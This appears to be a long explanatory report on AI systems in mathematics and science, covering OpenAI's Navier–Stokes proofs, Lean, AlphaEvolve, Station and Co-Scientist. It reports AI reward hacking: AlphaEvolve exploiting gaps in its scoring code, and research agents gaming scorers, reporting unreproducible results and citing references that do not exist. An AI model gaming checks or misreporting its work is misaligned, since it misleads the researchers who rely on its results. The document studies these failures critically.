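The rumour that started OpenAI's effort was partly wrong. OpenAI later realised that it was about Alpöge and Buckmaster, who had solved the Euler equations with a smooth force but not a Millennium problem. The rumour was still useful, because a report that someone has solved a problem makes it much less likely that the problem is impossible or hopelessly expensive. In the earlier example of a problem that had withstood $1 million of effort, knowing for certain that it was solvable would raise the next tenfold increase's chance of success from 10% to 25%.

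Buckmaster suspected that more than a rumour had reached OpenAI. He had put his drafts into Codex throughout the project, and hardly anyone else he knew of was trying to use a smooth force. He asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions and said he got no answer. He also said that Bubeck had wanted to leave Alpöge out as an author because he worked for a competitor. But Buckmaster said he didn't know whether OpenAI had used his data and wasn't accusing anyone, and he called for an independent investigation.

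OpenAI answered that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before it became public. At first it said it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reported that OpenAI told the New York Times a day later that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system. Bubeck denied trying to take credit away from Alpöge but apologised for one remark, TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reported. OpenAI acknowledged that the pair had been first to solve the Euler equations with a force, and said it would not claim the prize.

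The proofs don't show whether OpenAI copied the pair's work. Bubeck said that OpenAI's Euler proof used totally different means from the pair's, but the Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method to theirs, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. That similarity is weak evidence of copying because the official problem mentions the force, OpenAI had assigned groups to every version of the problem, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers were public. The later denial covers the pair's August breakthrough but not their earlier months of work.

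Whatever happened, researchers now have a reason to keep promising work secret. Tao warned that even a rumour could prompt an AI effort large enough to finish a problem before the original project reached its potential, and that this could undo centuries of open science. Secrecy would slow everyone else, including people using AI, because OpenAI's agents also depended on others' published ideas.

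On November 20, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. If it holds up, statements A and B are false and the loophole is closed. Their strategy, which differs from the layers, is to compute an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution lies close to it. *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the paper is 79 pages long and its Lean version has about 600,000 lines, but that the pair had not yet released a numerical calculation the proof depends on, so the result was still unconfirmed. Buckmaster wrote, "After last time, we couldn't risk waiting," and said that the text was unpolished and that language models had helped a great deal with writing it.

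### Why a proof checker makes mass search affordable

A small error can invalidate a long proof. If a proof has a thousand steps and each independently has a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 37%. Language models can also write wrong proofs that look convincing. Suppose a search produces a hundred long candidate proofs, one of them correct, and an expert needs a month to check each one. Checking them all would take about eight years.

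Lean removes most of that work. The author writes each definition and step in a formal language, and a small program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and from results already in the library. A wrong proof fails at a particular line. The check doesn't depend on the author's reputation or on how many failed attempts came before, so someone can run ten thousand agents without finding a referee for each one.

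Until recently, translation into Lean was too laborious for this. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) cites a 2005 estimate that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook takes 40 hours. Cook assumed that a page of research takes 20 times as long, so OpenAI's 166-page paper would take 132,800 hours of human work. OpenAI needed 17 hours, so he concluded that the time required had fallen by four orders of magnitude.

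But the 17 hours are elapsed time, and many copies of the model may have been working in parallel. A commenter on Cook's article put the computing cost of the formalisation at $1 million to $2 million, about a tenth of what the human work would have cost. If that guess is right, the formalisation saved much less money than Cook's comparison suggests, though it still saved a very large amount of time.

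In OpenAI's account, Lean appears only after the agents had found the proof. For the first 88 hours they apparently had to judge ideas and drafts without it, so the run also depended on the model noticing most of its own mistakes. Once the proof had been checked in Lean, other mathematicians had a reason to believe the result within days instead of after a long review.

A person still has to check that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians meant to prove. In October, OpenAI released about 700 papers with AI-generated mathematics, some accompanied by Lean code. *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update* (Cole, 2026) reports that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard found 38 cases where the paper and the code didn't match. Sometimes the code used a different argument from the paper, and sometimes it didn't correctly state the paper's main theorem. Leonardo de Moura, a co-founder of the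 organisation that develops Lean, considers an incorrectly stated theorem serious. A different argument worries him less, since the theorem still holds if the code proves it.

People must also check what the code assumes. The Lean version of Alpöge and Buckmaster's November proof assumes that a certain numerical solution exists, which the unreleased calculation is supposed to supply. Faisal reported that the authors had so far published only a digital fingerprint of the calculation file, so nobody outside the team could check it. Still, checking a theorem's statement and assumptions is far less work than checking 166 pages of argument.

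### Proofs that people don't yet understand

Buckmaster called the first machine-written proof Alpöge sent him the most horrendous he had ever read. Lean confirmed that work on August 22, but more than two weeks later the pair were still trying to make it readable. Tao learned the main ideas from Buckmaster in a half-hour phone call. He thinks the main value of the work is in explaining such ideas, and that solving the problem is only a proxy for gaining understanding. Two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Brumfiel (2026) reported in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* that mathematicians were learning little from the solution.

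The gap has grown since then. In November, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked that day's three new results by how well people had digested them:

- The proof that the Euler equations blow up without a force, which Alpöge and Buckmaster wrote with Matei Coiculescu, was readable.
- Their Navier–Stokes proof had a clear strategy but still needed a proper write-up.
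- The third result was a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had produced it with an internal AI model, and it existed only as an enormous amount of Lean code.

The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the Riemann proof the next day, according to the Taiwanese news report *7道百萬數學題 AI宣稱攻下2道半* (陳, 2026). Nine days after the announcement, nobody had explained the ideas behind the proof. Five experts chosen by OpenAI also accepted its October proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. They admitted that they didn't fully understand the proof.

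Three of the seven Millennium problems were still open in early December: P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture. OpenAI had published partial results on the last two. Half of the Yang–Mills problem was also open, because no one had proved that the theory has a "mass gap", a smallest possible mass for its particles. The Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002 and 2003, is still the only one for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has awarded a prize. The institute's rules require publication and at least two years of general acceptance. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the Riemann proof historic but said the institute would not hurry, since acceptance depends on understanding as well as correctness.

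Martin Vechev, a computer scientist at ETH Zurich whose group audits AI-generated proofs, told Cole that there aren't enough human experts to check many of them. His group built HumanLean to make formal proofs easier to read. In a test on nine papers, reviewers found no mismatches between the papers and its code, but the test was small compared with the 700 papers that OpenAI released in one month.

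How much this backlog slows mathematics down depends on what people want from a proof. Hundreds of theorems that assumed the Riemann hypothesis became unconditional as soon as Lean accepted the proof, even though nobody could explain it. Agents can build on work that people haven't worked through, as they did when OpenAI gave them the new Euler proof within days of its discovery. But mathematicians who want to use the ideas behind the Riemann proof on other problems first have to extract them from the code.

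## Searching with and without an automatic score: AlphaEvolve and Station

A proof checker can verify a finished proof, but it can't rank unfinished attempts by how close they are. A test that times software can rank every version, so an AI system can improve a program a little at a time. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, searches for programs that raise an automatic score. Station is a simulated research community whose AI agents have worked on open-ended problems without an automatic score.

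### How AlphaEvolve searches

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes an evolutionary search over computer programs. The search keeps a population of programs, uses language models to alter copies of the better ones, and repeats.

1. The user writes a starting program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that may change. The user also writes a scoring function, which runs a candidate and returns one or more numbers, with higher meaning better.
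2. AlphaEvolve draws a parent program from its database, along with some other past programs for inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
3. A language model proposes edits to the parent. The 2025 version used two models, a fast one for the number of ideas and a stronger one for occasional better ideas.
4. The scoring function runs the edited program. It can start with a small, quick test, so that only promising candidates reach the expensive ones.
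5. The new program goes into the database with its score, and the loop starts again.

The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones, because a mediocre program may contain an idea that later leads to a better program.

For most of the mathematical problems, the evolved program searches for the answer within a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, rather than being the answer itself. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, explain that this helps because calling a language model is slow and expensive, but one call can produce a search program that then tries millions of candidates cheaply.

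AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (grids of numbers) with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. The new method works for complex numbers and is the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. AlphaEvolve also beat the best known method for 13 other matrix sizes.

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 other mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and improved it on about 20%. Some improvements were tiny. On one problem posed by Paul Erdős, it lowered an upper bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

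Small gains can matter more in engineering. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7% of the company's computing capacity on average. It also sped up a calculation used in training Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. Finding the speedup took days instead of the several months engineers would have needed.

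### What more compute bought

Georgiev and colleagues later ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and measured how compute affected the results on one of them. The search beat the published record much sooner with 20 parallel threads than with 2, but it needed more calls to the language model in total. This is probably because each thread starts many of its attempts before it can use what the others have found.

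They also compared a cheap language model with one that cost about 15 times as much per token read and 30 times as much per token written. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls to do equally well, so it was still roughly 7 to 15 times cheaper. Beating the record with it cost a few dollars. But on a harder problem, it never found the most elaborate constructions.

AlphaEvolve did significantly worse on the same compute budget when Novikov and colleagues made it edit the original program every time instead of building on earlier successes. An automatic score makes it possible to build on successes because it shows, after every attempt, whether the result is worth developing further. Better models also help. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of proposals, while its predecessor, FunSearch, used smaller models and needed millions.

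A hint can help more than extra compute. One of the harder problems was to find small Nikodym sets, which are sets of points in a finite grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. In a grid of *q* × *q* points, AlphaEvolve at first left out only about *q* log *q* of them. The researchers then told it that leaving out about *q*^1.5 was possible, without saying how. It immediately found sets that left out a number of points of that order, and it eventually matched the known result. The rumour that started OpenAI's Navier–Stokes search helped in a similar way.

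People also have to decide what to score. Georgiev and colleagues needed up to a few hours on average to set up a problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Both can be true if a first run is quick to set up but it takes many runs to learn what the score should have been.

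The method also works without Google's software. The open-source system in *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. Georgiev and colleagues think such searches mainly find combinations of standard ideas that nobody had had time to try. They think AlphaEvolve is probably the wrong tool for problems that require a deep new insight.

### How search exploits a flawed score

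A search can raise its score without solving the problem. Suppose the goal is to find a function that is never negative. The scoring code can't check infinitely many points, so it checks a thousand. The search may find a function that dips below zero between those points and scores better than any valid function. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit gaps of this kind and called it a "cheating phenomenon".

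The earlier example assumed a test that wrongly passes one bad candidate in a hundred, at random. An evolutionary search makes such mistakes systematic. If a program happens to trigger a mistake in its favour, its high score makes it a likely parent, and its descendants exploit the mistake more thoroughly. Extra compute can therefore make the results worse when the score is flawed.

*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) looked for such problems in 75 papers that five AI research systems had written about computing tasks with automatic scores. Some of the code exploited the scoring program instead of solving the task. In the worst system's papers, only 42% of the reported scores could be reproduced, and up to 21% of one system's references didn't exist. The system that did best was the researchers' own, so the ranking deserves some caution. The other systems' failures are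 still a good reason to rerun the code before trusting a paper's results.

Some surprising results are true, though. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour by learning systems, many from the researchers who saw it. Some systems exploited loopholes, but others made real discoveries, including designs for quantum-optics experiments that had seemed impossible.

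One defence is to limit what the search can change. AlphaEvolve's data-centre rule only ranked machines that Google's scheduler had already found suitable for a job, so a bad rule could waste capacity but couldn't send a job to a machine unable to run it. Novikov and colleagues also tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not used. For the matrix problem, the scoring code rounded each solution's entries to whole or half numbers, so an approximate method couldn't pass.

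A correct score can still give the search too little guidance. One of Georgiev and colleagues' problems asks for an arrangement of cylinders in which every pair touches. A count of touching pairs would stay the same as two cylinders moved closer together, and rise only when they touched. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked better.

### Station: six agents without a score

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tested what agents can find when nobody can write a scoring function. They took the main research questions from three papers that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had selected for talks. The agents received the questions and the experimental materials, such as a trained neural network, but not the papers' findings. They had no web access and no human help.

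Six agents worked together, three running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Claude Opus 4.8 and one on GPT-5.5. Each agent took one turn per round for 300 rounds. The agents chose their own directions, asked a coding assistant to run experiments, sent each other messages and published papers in a shared archive. At the end, another AI system combined their results into a report of about 8,000 words.

Before the runs, Du and Chung divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 items. An item counted as rediscovered only if the report stated essentially the same finding and gave evidence for it. GPT-5.5 graded the reports. An author of one of the original papers checked six reports without knowing which system had produced them, and agreed with 64 of the 66 grades.

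The table compares Station with two other systems by the average share of findings each recovered over three runs. OpenAI's Codex Multiagent-v2 has a lead agent that delegates work to others. AI Scientist-v2, from Sakana AI, explores a branching tree of experiments under central control and writes up the results. The ranges for AI Scientist-v2 cover versions using three different language models.

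| Research question | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an AI trained on a box-pushing game form plans? | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Do a language model's outputs have a simple underlying structure? | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| How do recurrent neural networks store information over time? | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

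Du and Chung ran the other systems until their experiments had taken at least as much time as Station's did on average. They didn't match the number of tokens the models wrote, but this doesn't explain Station's lead. On the question about recurrent networks, AI Scientist-v2 wrote at least four times as many tokens as Station and recovered far less.

Station had two mechanisms to stop agents from giving up on hard questions. An agent called the Supervisor made the others commit to a research direction for at least 60 rounds and rejected almost all requests to change it sooner. The Supervisor wasn't allowed to suggest ideas. Every 50 rounds, each agent also had to review its own work as an outside expert would, a step Du and Chung call Meta Reflection.

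When Du and Chung removed both mechanisms, recovery on the planning question fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. The agents still found signs of plans inside the network but less often tested whether changing them changed the AI's behaviour. The lower score is still about three times the best result of the other systems, so most of Station's lead on that question must come from something else, perhaps the mixture of models, the shared archive or the freedom to pursue separate directions. Du and Chung didn't test these separately.

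Running Station beyond 100 rounds made little difference. It had recovered 61.2% of the findings after 100 rounds and 62.7% after 300, a gain well within the variation between runs. The extra 200 rounds more than doubled the number of tokens used.

### The streetlight effect and poor judgement of value

The agents were better at detecting a phenomenon than at explaining it or showing its consequences. They recovered nearly all the findings about the structure of the language model's outputs, but only 18.5% of those about using that structure to predict or generate text. On the planning question, they missed that the AI plans in both directions, forward from the boxes and backward from their targets. They recovered only 7.4% of the findings about how some recurrent networks abruptly forget old information.

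Du and Chung attribute part of this to the streetlight effect, the tendency to study what is easy to study instead of what matters. In the recurrent-network task, the original paper explained how networks store and forget information. Although the agents had not been given a score to raise, they often tried to improve the networks' memory, which they could measure, instead of explaining how it worked.

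The agents also had poor judgement about which questions were worth asking. Du and Chung asked one of the planning paper's authors to rate 24 research proposals in which the agents went beyond the paper's findings. The author gave 75% of them 1 or 2 points out of 5, mostly because they dealt with minor details.

That is one person's opinion, and researchers often disagree about each other's work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which two committees at a large AI conference reviewed the same papers. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. The low ratings would be easier to interpret if the author had also rated proposals by human researchers without knowing who wrote them.

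### What rediscovery can show

Rediscovering a finding shows that agents can get from a question to a supported answer by choosing and running their own experiments. It doesn't show that they could have produced the original paper, for two main reasons.

The agents may have seen the answers, since the planning paper came out in April 2025 and some of the models had training data from as late as January 2026. Du and Chung reply that the models couldn't recover most of the findings when asked directly, and that the other systems failed with the same models. They also required experimental evidence for every finding. This makes simple recall an unlikely explanation, but a vague memory could still have helped an agent choose the right experiment. The planning paper is the oldest of the three and also had the highest recovery, though three papers are too few to conclude much from this.

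People also chose the questions. Each came from a paper that reviewers had judged outstanding, so people already knew it had an interesting answer that researchers could reach. In the model of unknown difficulty, this rules out unsolvable and very difficult problems. The wording of the questions also helps the agents, since asking whether an AI forms plans suggests looking for plans. Agents did worst on the recurrent-network question, where they had to train the networks themselves and had more freedom over what to study. Chung is also a co-author of the planning paper, so the test wasn't fully independent of the people who built Station.

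Du and Chung also ran two tasks that had no paper to match. One was on subliminal learning, in which a language model passes on a preference through unrelated data. For example, a model that prefers cats writes lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers comes to prefer cats too. The agents found that the preference passed on best when the training method could make an intermediate number of independent changes to the second model. Human researchers had separately reached the same result, but later work showed that the pattern disappeared with better-tuned training and enough data.

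A more original finding held up better. When the agents restricted the training to the model's early layers, the share of answers naming cats rose from about 4% to 30%. Du and Chung repeated the experiment with four other animals and found the same effect. But they had picked this result out of the agents' output by hand, so identifying it still depended partly on human judgement.

Kirgis and colleagues avoided leaked answers by using two unpublished papers. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 each paper's question, six days and $3,000 in model credit, then asked the original authors to review the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. A repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways.

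These agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised their work, they mostly added caveats instead of changing the research. Both runs ended with more than half of the credit unspent, and a larger compute budget doesn't help an agent that stops early. The study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions. Its results are compatible with Station's, since an agent can recover many separate findings without producing a good paper, and Station's Supervisor was meant to prevent early changes of direction.

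### Do agents still stall while experts keep improving?

Roberta Raileanu, who leads Google DeepMind's open-endedness team, argued in a 2026 talk that AI agents improve quickly on a research problem and then stall, while human experts keep improving. Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* (2026), which reports the talk, doesn't name the study behind this claim.

The most likely source is *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which compared agents with human experts on seven machine-learning engineering tasks. With two hours each, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total they scored twice as high as the agents. *PaperBench* (2025) found a similar pattern when people and OpenAI's o1 model tried to replicate AI research papers. The model led early, but its score barely rose after the first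 hour, and people were ahead after 24 hours.

The important finding is that people gained more than agents from the same extra time. The flattening curve isn't surprising by itself, because logarithmic returns plotted against hours always look flat eventually.

Both studies used models from 2024, and later evidence is mixed:

- *AIRA₂* presents an agent that reached an average percentile rank of 81.5% on a set of machine-learning competitions after 24 hours and 83.1% after 72. Tripling the time added little, but the agent also beat the best published human result on 6 of 20 research tasks.
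- In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026), two agents levelled off early on similar competitions, while a third, which spent more time planning at the start, kept improving.
- *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents that carried over experience from earlier tasks found good solutions sooner, but agents starting afresh often caught up near the deadline.

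Newer agents still make most of their gains early, but they can level off above the human record, and when they level off depends partly on how they organise their work. None of these results shows how human experts would have done over the same hours, so we don't know whether people would still overtake the agents. Kirgis and colleagues list several other scored tasks on which agents have beaten experts. On open-ended questions, their own study and Station's small gain after round 100 suggest that stalling is still common, at least for models up to GPT-5.6 Sol.

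Raileanu thinks this is because we have good methods of searching for anything we can measure, but can't yet measure what makes a discovery good. She suggested asking a language model to judge which ideas people would find interesting, so that a search keeps some ideas that aren't useful yet. Station's Meta Reflection does something similar, but Station's agents still spent much of their time on questions that an expert found minor.

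## Biological hypotheses: Google's Co-Scientist

Only experiments can settle a question such as how bacteria exchange genes, and they take weeks or years. Biologists have no program that can score the possible answers. Google's Co-Scientist uses language models to judge which hypotheses deserve an experiment. It generates many hypotheses, stages debates over which are best, and gives researchers a short ranked list. Google DeepMind (2026) opened it to individual researchers in May.

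### A tournament of hypotheses

Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a team of agents that run on Google's Gemini models. A researcher states a goal in ordinary language, along with any constraints, and can add ideas or criticism at any point. A supervising agent then divides the computing among six kinds of agent:

- Generation agents search the literature and propose hypotheses, partly by simulating debates between scientists.
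- Reflection agents criticise the proposals. They can search the web, which in tests stopped the system from putting forward ideas that seemed new but were implausible.
- Ranking agents compare hypotheses in pairs and pick a winner.
- Evolution agents revise the strongest hypotheses.
- Proximity agents estimate how closely related the hypotheses are.
- Meta-review agents look for patterns in the wins and losses, and the other agents use this feedback in the next round.

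More compute buys more hypotheses, more matches and more rounds of revision. The matches produce Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. On the usual scale, the chance that hypothesis A beats hypothesis B is

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)),

where *R*_A and *R*_B are their ratings. A hypothesis rated 200 points above another should beat it about 76% of the time.

### Does a higher rating mean a better hypothesis?

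Co-Scientist's hypotheses received steadily higher ratings as it used more compute. Gottweis and colleagues ran it on 203 research goals and divided each run into ten equal periods. On average, both the best hypothesis and the top ten were rated higher in later periods, and the researchers saw no sign of levelling off. On 15 difficult biomedical goals, Co-Scientist's ratings eventually exceeded those of the "best guess" from the experts who had set the goals and of the answers from several reasoning models. Two of those models, OpenAI's o3-mini-high and DeepSeek R1, were competitive while using much less compute.

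But a language model judges the matches, and the agents learn from earlier results when they revise, so the hypotheses may be getting closer to the truth or only more convincing to Gemini. AlphaEvolve exploited gaps in its scoring code, and weaknesses in a language model's judgment are much harder to find than a bug in a program.

Human experts gave Co-Scientist only weak support. They ranked the outputs of four AI systems on 11 of the goals, without knowing which system had produced each output. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36 (1 is the top), but random ranking would average 2.5, and with only 11 goals, luck could easily account for the difference. The experts scored its hypotheses 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact.

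None of this shows whether the ranking predicts success in the laboratory. To find out, a laboratory would have to test hypotheses from the top, middle and bottom of the list without knowing their ranks. The tests so far weren't designed that way. In a project on acute myeloid leukaemia, for example, Co-Scientist suggested existing drugs that might treat the disease, and experts sifted the suggestions before testing. Several of the drugs then killed leukaemia cells at doses that patients could plausibly receive. That result is useful, but the experts' choices may have contributed as much to it as the ranking did.

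### The superbug puzzle

The best-known test of Co-Scientist concerns phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and delivers the DNA. Some pieces of bacterial DNA, called cf-PICIs, spread in a similar way. They carry genes for heads but not tails, so they have to take tails from phages. Since a tail can attach only to certain bacteria, it was unclear how cf-PICIs had reached so many species.

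José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London found that the heads can use tails from phages that infect unrelated species. With a different tail, the same DNA can enter a different kind of bacterium. He, Patkowski and colleagues (2025) call this "tail piracy". It can help spread antibiotic resistance.

Penadés gave Co-Scientist the problem in 2024, before his team had published its answer. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that the system returned five ranked explanations within two days, and that the first was the one his team had spent most of a decade establishing. Surprised, Penadés asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it didn't. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reported that the system had received only the research question, the introduction to the team's paper and its list of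 references, and that a pending patent had kept the result secret.

Comparing the two days with the decade is misleading, because the team had to do the experiments as well as think of the explanation. Having the right idea at the start would probably have saved them years, but they would still have had to confirm it.

A more serious objection is that the team had already published much of the idea. The title of its 2023 paper said that a family of these elements "only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature". New Scientist reported in 2025 that Co-Scientist had been able to use this paper. A reader who knows that the elements steal tails needs only one more step to explain how they cross between species.

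Penadés replied that the pieces were all public but scattered, and that the system had put them together. In 2023 his team still thought the elements took tails only from phages infecting the same cell. The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?* recounts that the researchers had failed to find the missing step for years, although they knew the earlier paper better than anyone.

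So the step was short, but experts had missed it. A tool that reliably found such steps would be valuable, since there are probably many of them in the literature. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons that she wasn't surprised an AI could combine existing information this way, but she considered the Google study more of a showcase.

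The test doesn't establish how reliable the tool is, because one success isn't enough to estimate how often the top-ranked hypothesis is wrong. Penadés's team could check the answer at once because it had deliberately set a question it had already answered, as he explained in Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*. The other four explanations weren't all wasted. Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues (2025), in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, report that some of the five opened new lines of research in their laboratories.

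### Three drug targets against two

Gary Peltz's laboratory at Stanford University tested hypotheses that nobody yet knew to be true or false. Liver fibrosis is a build-up of scar tissue that kills about a million people a year and has few treatments. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked Co-Scientist how fibrosis might depend on epigenomic changes, which alter how cells use their genes without changing the DNA sequence. Co-Scientist suggested blocking three kinds of protein involved in such changes. For comparison, Peltz read the literature and chose two other targets.

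The team tested drugs against all five in organoids, tiny liver-like structures grown from human stem cells. A protein called TGFβ makes the organoids form scar tissue. The researchers had altered the cells to glow when they produced collagen, the main material of scars.

| Target | Chosen by | Compounds tested | Effect on scarring |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDAC | Co-Scientist | 1 (vorinostat) | Blocked it |
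| BRD4 | Co-Scientist | 3 | All three blocked it |
| DNMT1 | Co-Scientist | 1 | None, and the compound was toxic |
| EZH2 | Peltz | 1 | None |
| SMARCA2/4 | Peltz | 1 | None |

Chance could easily produce the result people usually cite, that two of Co-Scientist's three drugs worked and neither of Peltz's two did. Suppose two of the five drugs were going to work, whoever picked them. Of the ten possible pairs, three consist entirely of Co-Scientist's drugs, so it would get this result 30% of the time even if it were no better than Peltz at choosing.

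Counting all seven compounds lowers the figure to 14%, but that exaggerates the evidence because three act on the same target. A larger test would settle the question fairly quickly. For example, if six of nine targets from Co-Scientist worked and none of six from Peltz did, the probability of getting that split by chance would be under 2%.

The contest may also have been unfair to Peltz. If his two targets had to differ from the three already on the list, he couldn't choose HDAC or BRD4, even if he thought they were the most promising. The contest also involved only one expert.

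Vorinostat wasn't an entirely new idea either. Earlier studies had found that the drug, which is approved for cancer, reduced liver fibrosis in rodents. Guan and colleagues call this evidence very limited and say that nobody had considered the drug as a treatment for the disease. But published evidence didn't guarantee that a drug would work in the organoids. Peltz chose EZH2 as a target because drugs that block it had reduced fibrosis in two kinds of mice, and the one he tested failed.

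### What a dish of cells leaves out

The researchers added each drug together with the TGFβ, so the experiment shows that vorinostat can prevent scarring. Most patients already have scars when they see a doctor, and a drug that prevents new ones may not remove them. The organoids also lack immune cells, which are important in many liver diseases.

Experiments in a dish can't show whether enough of a drug reaches the liver, what it does to other organs, or whether patients can tolerate it for years. Tolerability matters a lot for vorinostat, a cancer drug, because people may accept side effects in cancer treatment that they wouldn't accept for a slow disease. The team followed the organoids for less than two weeks after adding vorinostat, while fibrosis usually develops over years. Guan and colleagues note that many fibrosis drugs have looked promising before clinical trials and then failed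 in them.

According to *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), such results justify saying that a system produced candidates that received support in cell experiments, with experts guiding the work, but not that it discovered a treatment.

### Robin and Kosmos

Co-Scientist proposes experiments, while Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, also analyses the results and suggests what to do next. Clinical Laboratory International explains that Robin uses agents called Crow and Falcon to search the literature and one called Finch to analyse data. Its developers applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin suggested helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris, and people tested the drugs it proposed. One success was ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug. Robin then proposed a follow-up experiment on how the drug worked,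 which pointed to a possible new target. These were again tests on cells, and Robin's developers acknowledge that the treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials, Nature Asia reported.

Kosmos, from FutureHouse's spin-off Edison Scientific, starts with a dataset and a research goal. Its agents analyse the data and read papers for up to 12 hours, sharing their findings through a common record. In a 2025 evaluation, independent scientists judged 79% of the statements they checked in its reports to be accurate. Accuracy was about 86% for data analysis but only 58% for interpretations of the findings, so a laboratory that used those interpretations to choose its next experiment would often start from a mistake.

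In the same evaluation, scientists who worked with Kosmos found that the number of valuable findings grew in proportion to the number of research cycles, up to the 20 cycles tested. This suggests better returns to compute than the logarithmic returns described earlier, but the evidence covers a short range and relies on the users' own judgement.

### Twelve models with similar ideas

A thousand hypotheses are much less useful if most are versions of the same few ideas. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether using different models avoids this problem. They used 12 leading models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI, as well as 50 papers on AI for materials research and 52 from the journal *PLOS Biology*.

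In one task, each model read a summary of a paper's experiments and tried to recover the hypothesis behind them. This task has a right answer, so similar responses were desirable. In the other task, each model read the full paper and proposed new hypotheses that would extend it, so the researchers expected much more variety. Every model gave ten responses per paper in each task.

Bisht and colleagues compared the responses by converting each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measuring the cosine similarity between lists. Two texts with the same representation score 1, and unrelated ones score around 0. Changing the model changed the ideas only a little. For new hypotheses about the materials papers, the average similarity was 0.72 between responses from the same model and 0.64 between responses from different providers. The figures for biology were 0.76 and 0.69.

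They also calculated the Vendi score, which estimates how many really different items a collection contains. For *n* hypotheses, it is

exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ),

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of pairwise similarities after dividing it by *n*. Ten identical hypotheses score 1, and ten completely unrelated ones score 10. Ten hypotheses from one model scored 2.9 for materials and 2.6 for biology. Taking one from each of ten models raised the scores to only 3.6 and 3.1.

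As a rough illustration, suppose that each idea has a 10% chance of being right. Ten independent ideas would give a 65% chance that at least one is right. If we treat the Vendi score as the number of independent ideas, the chance is about 26% for ten hypotheses from one model and about 32% for ten from different models. Running more copies still helps, but much less than it would if their ideas were independent. The copies also tend to fail together, since whatever is wrong with one version of an idea is probably wrong with the others.

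These scores may exaggerate the problem. Hypotheses that extend the same paper will share much of its vocabulary, and two that predict opposite results can score as very similar. It would help to know how hypotheses from ten human researchers who had read the same papers would score.

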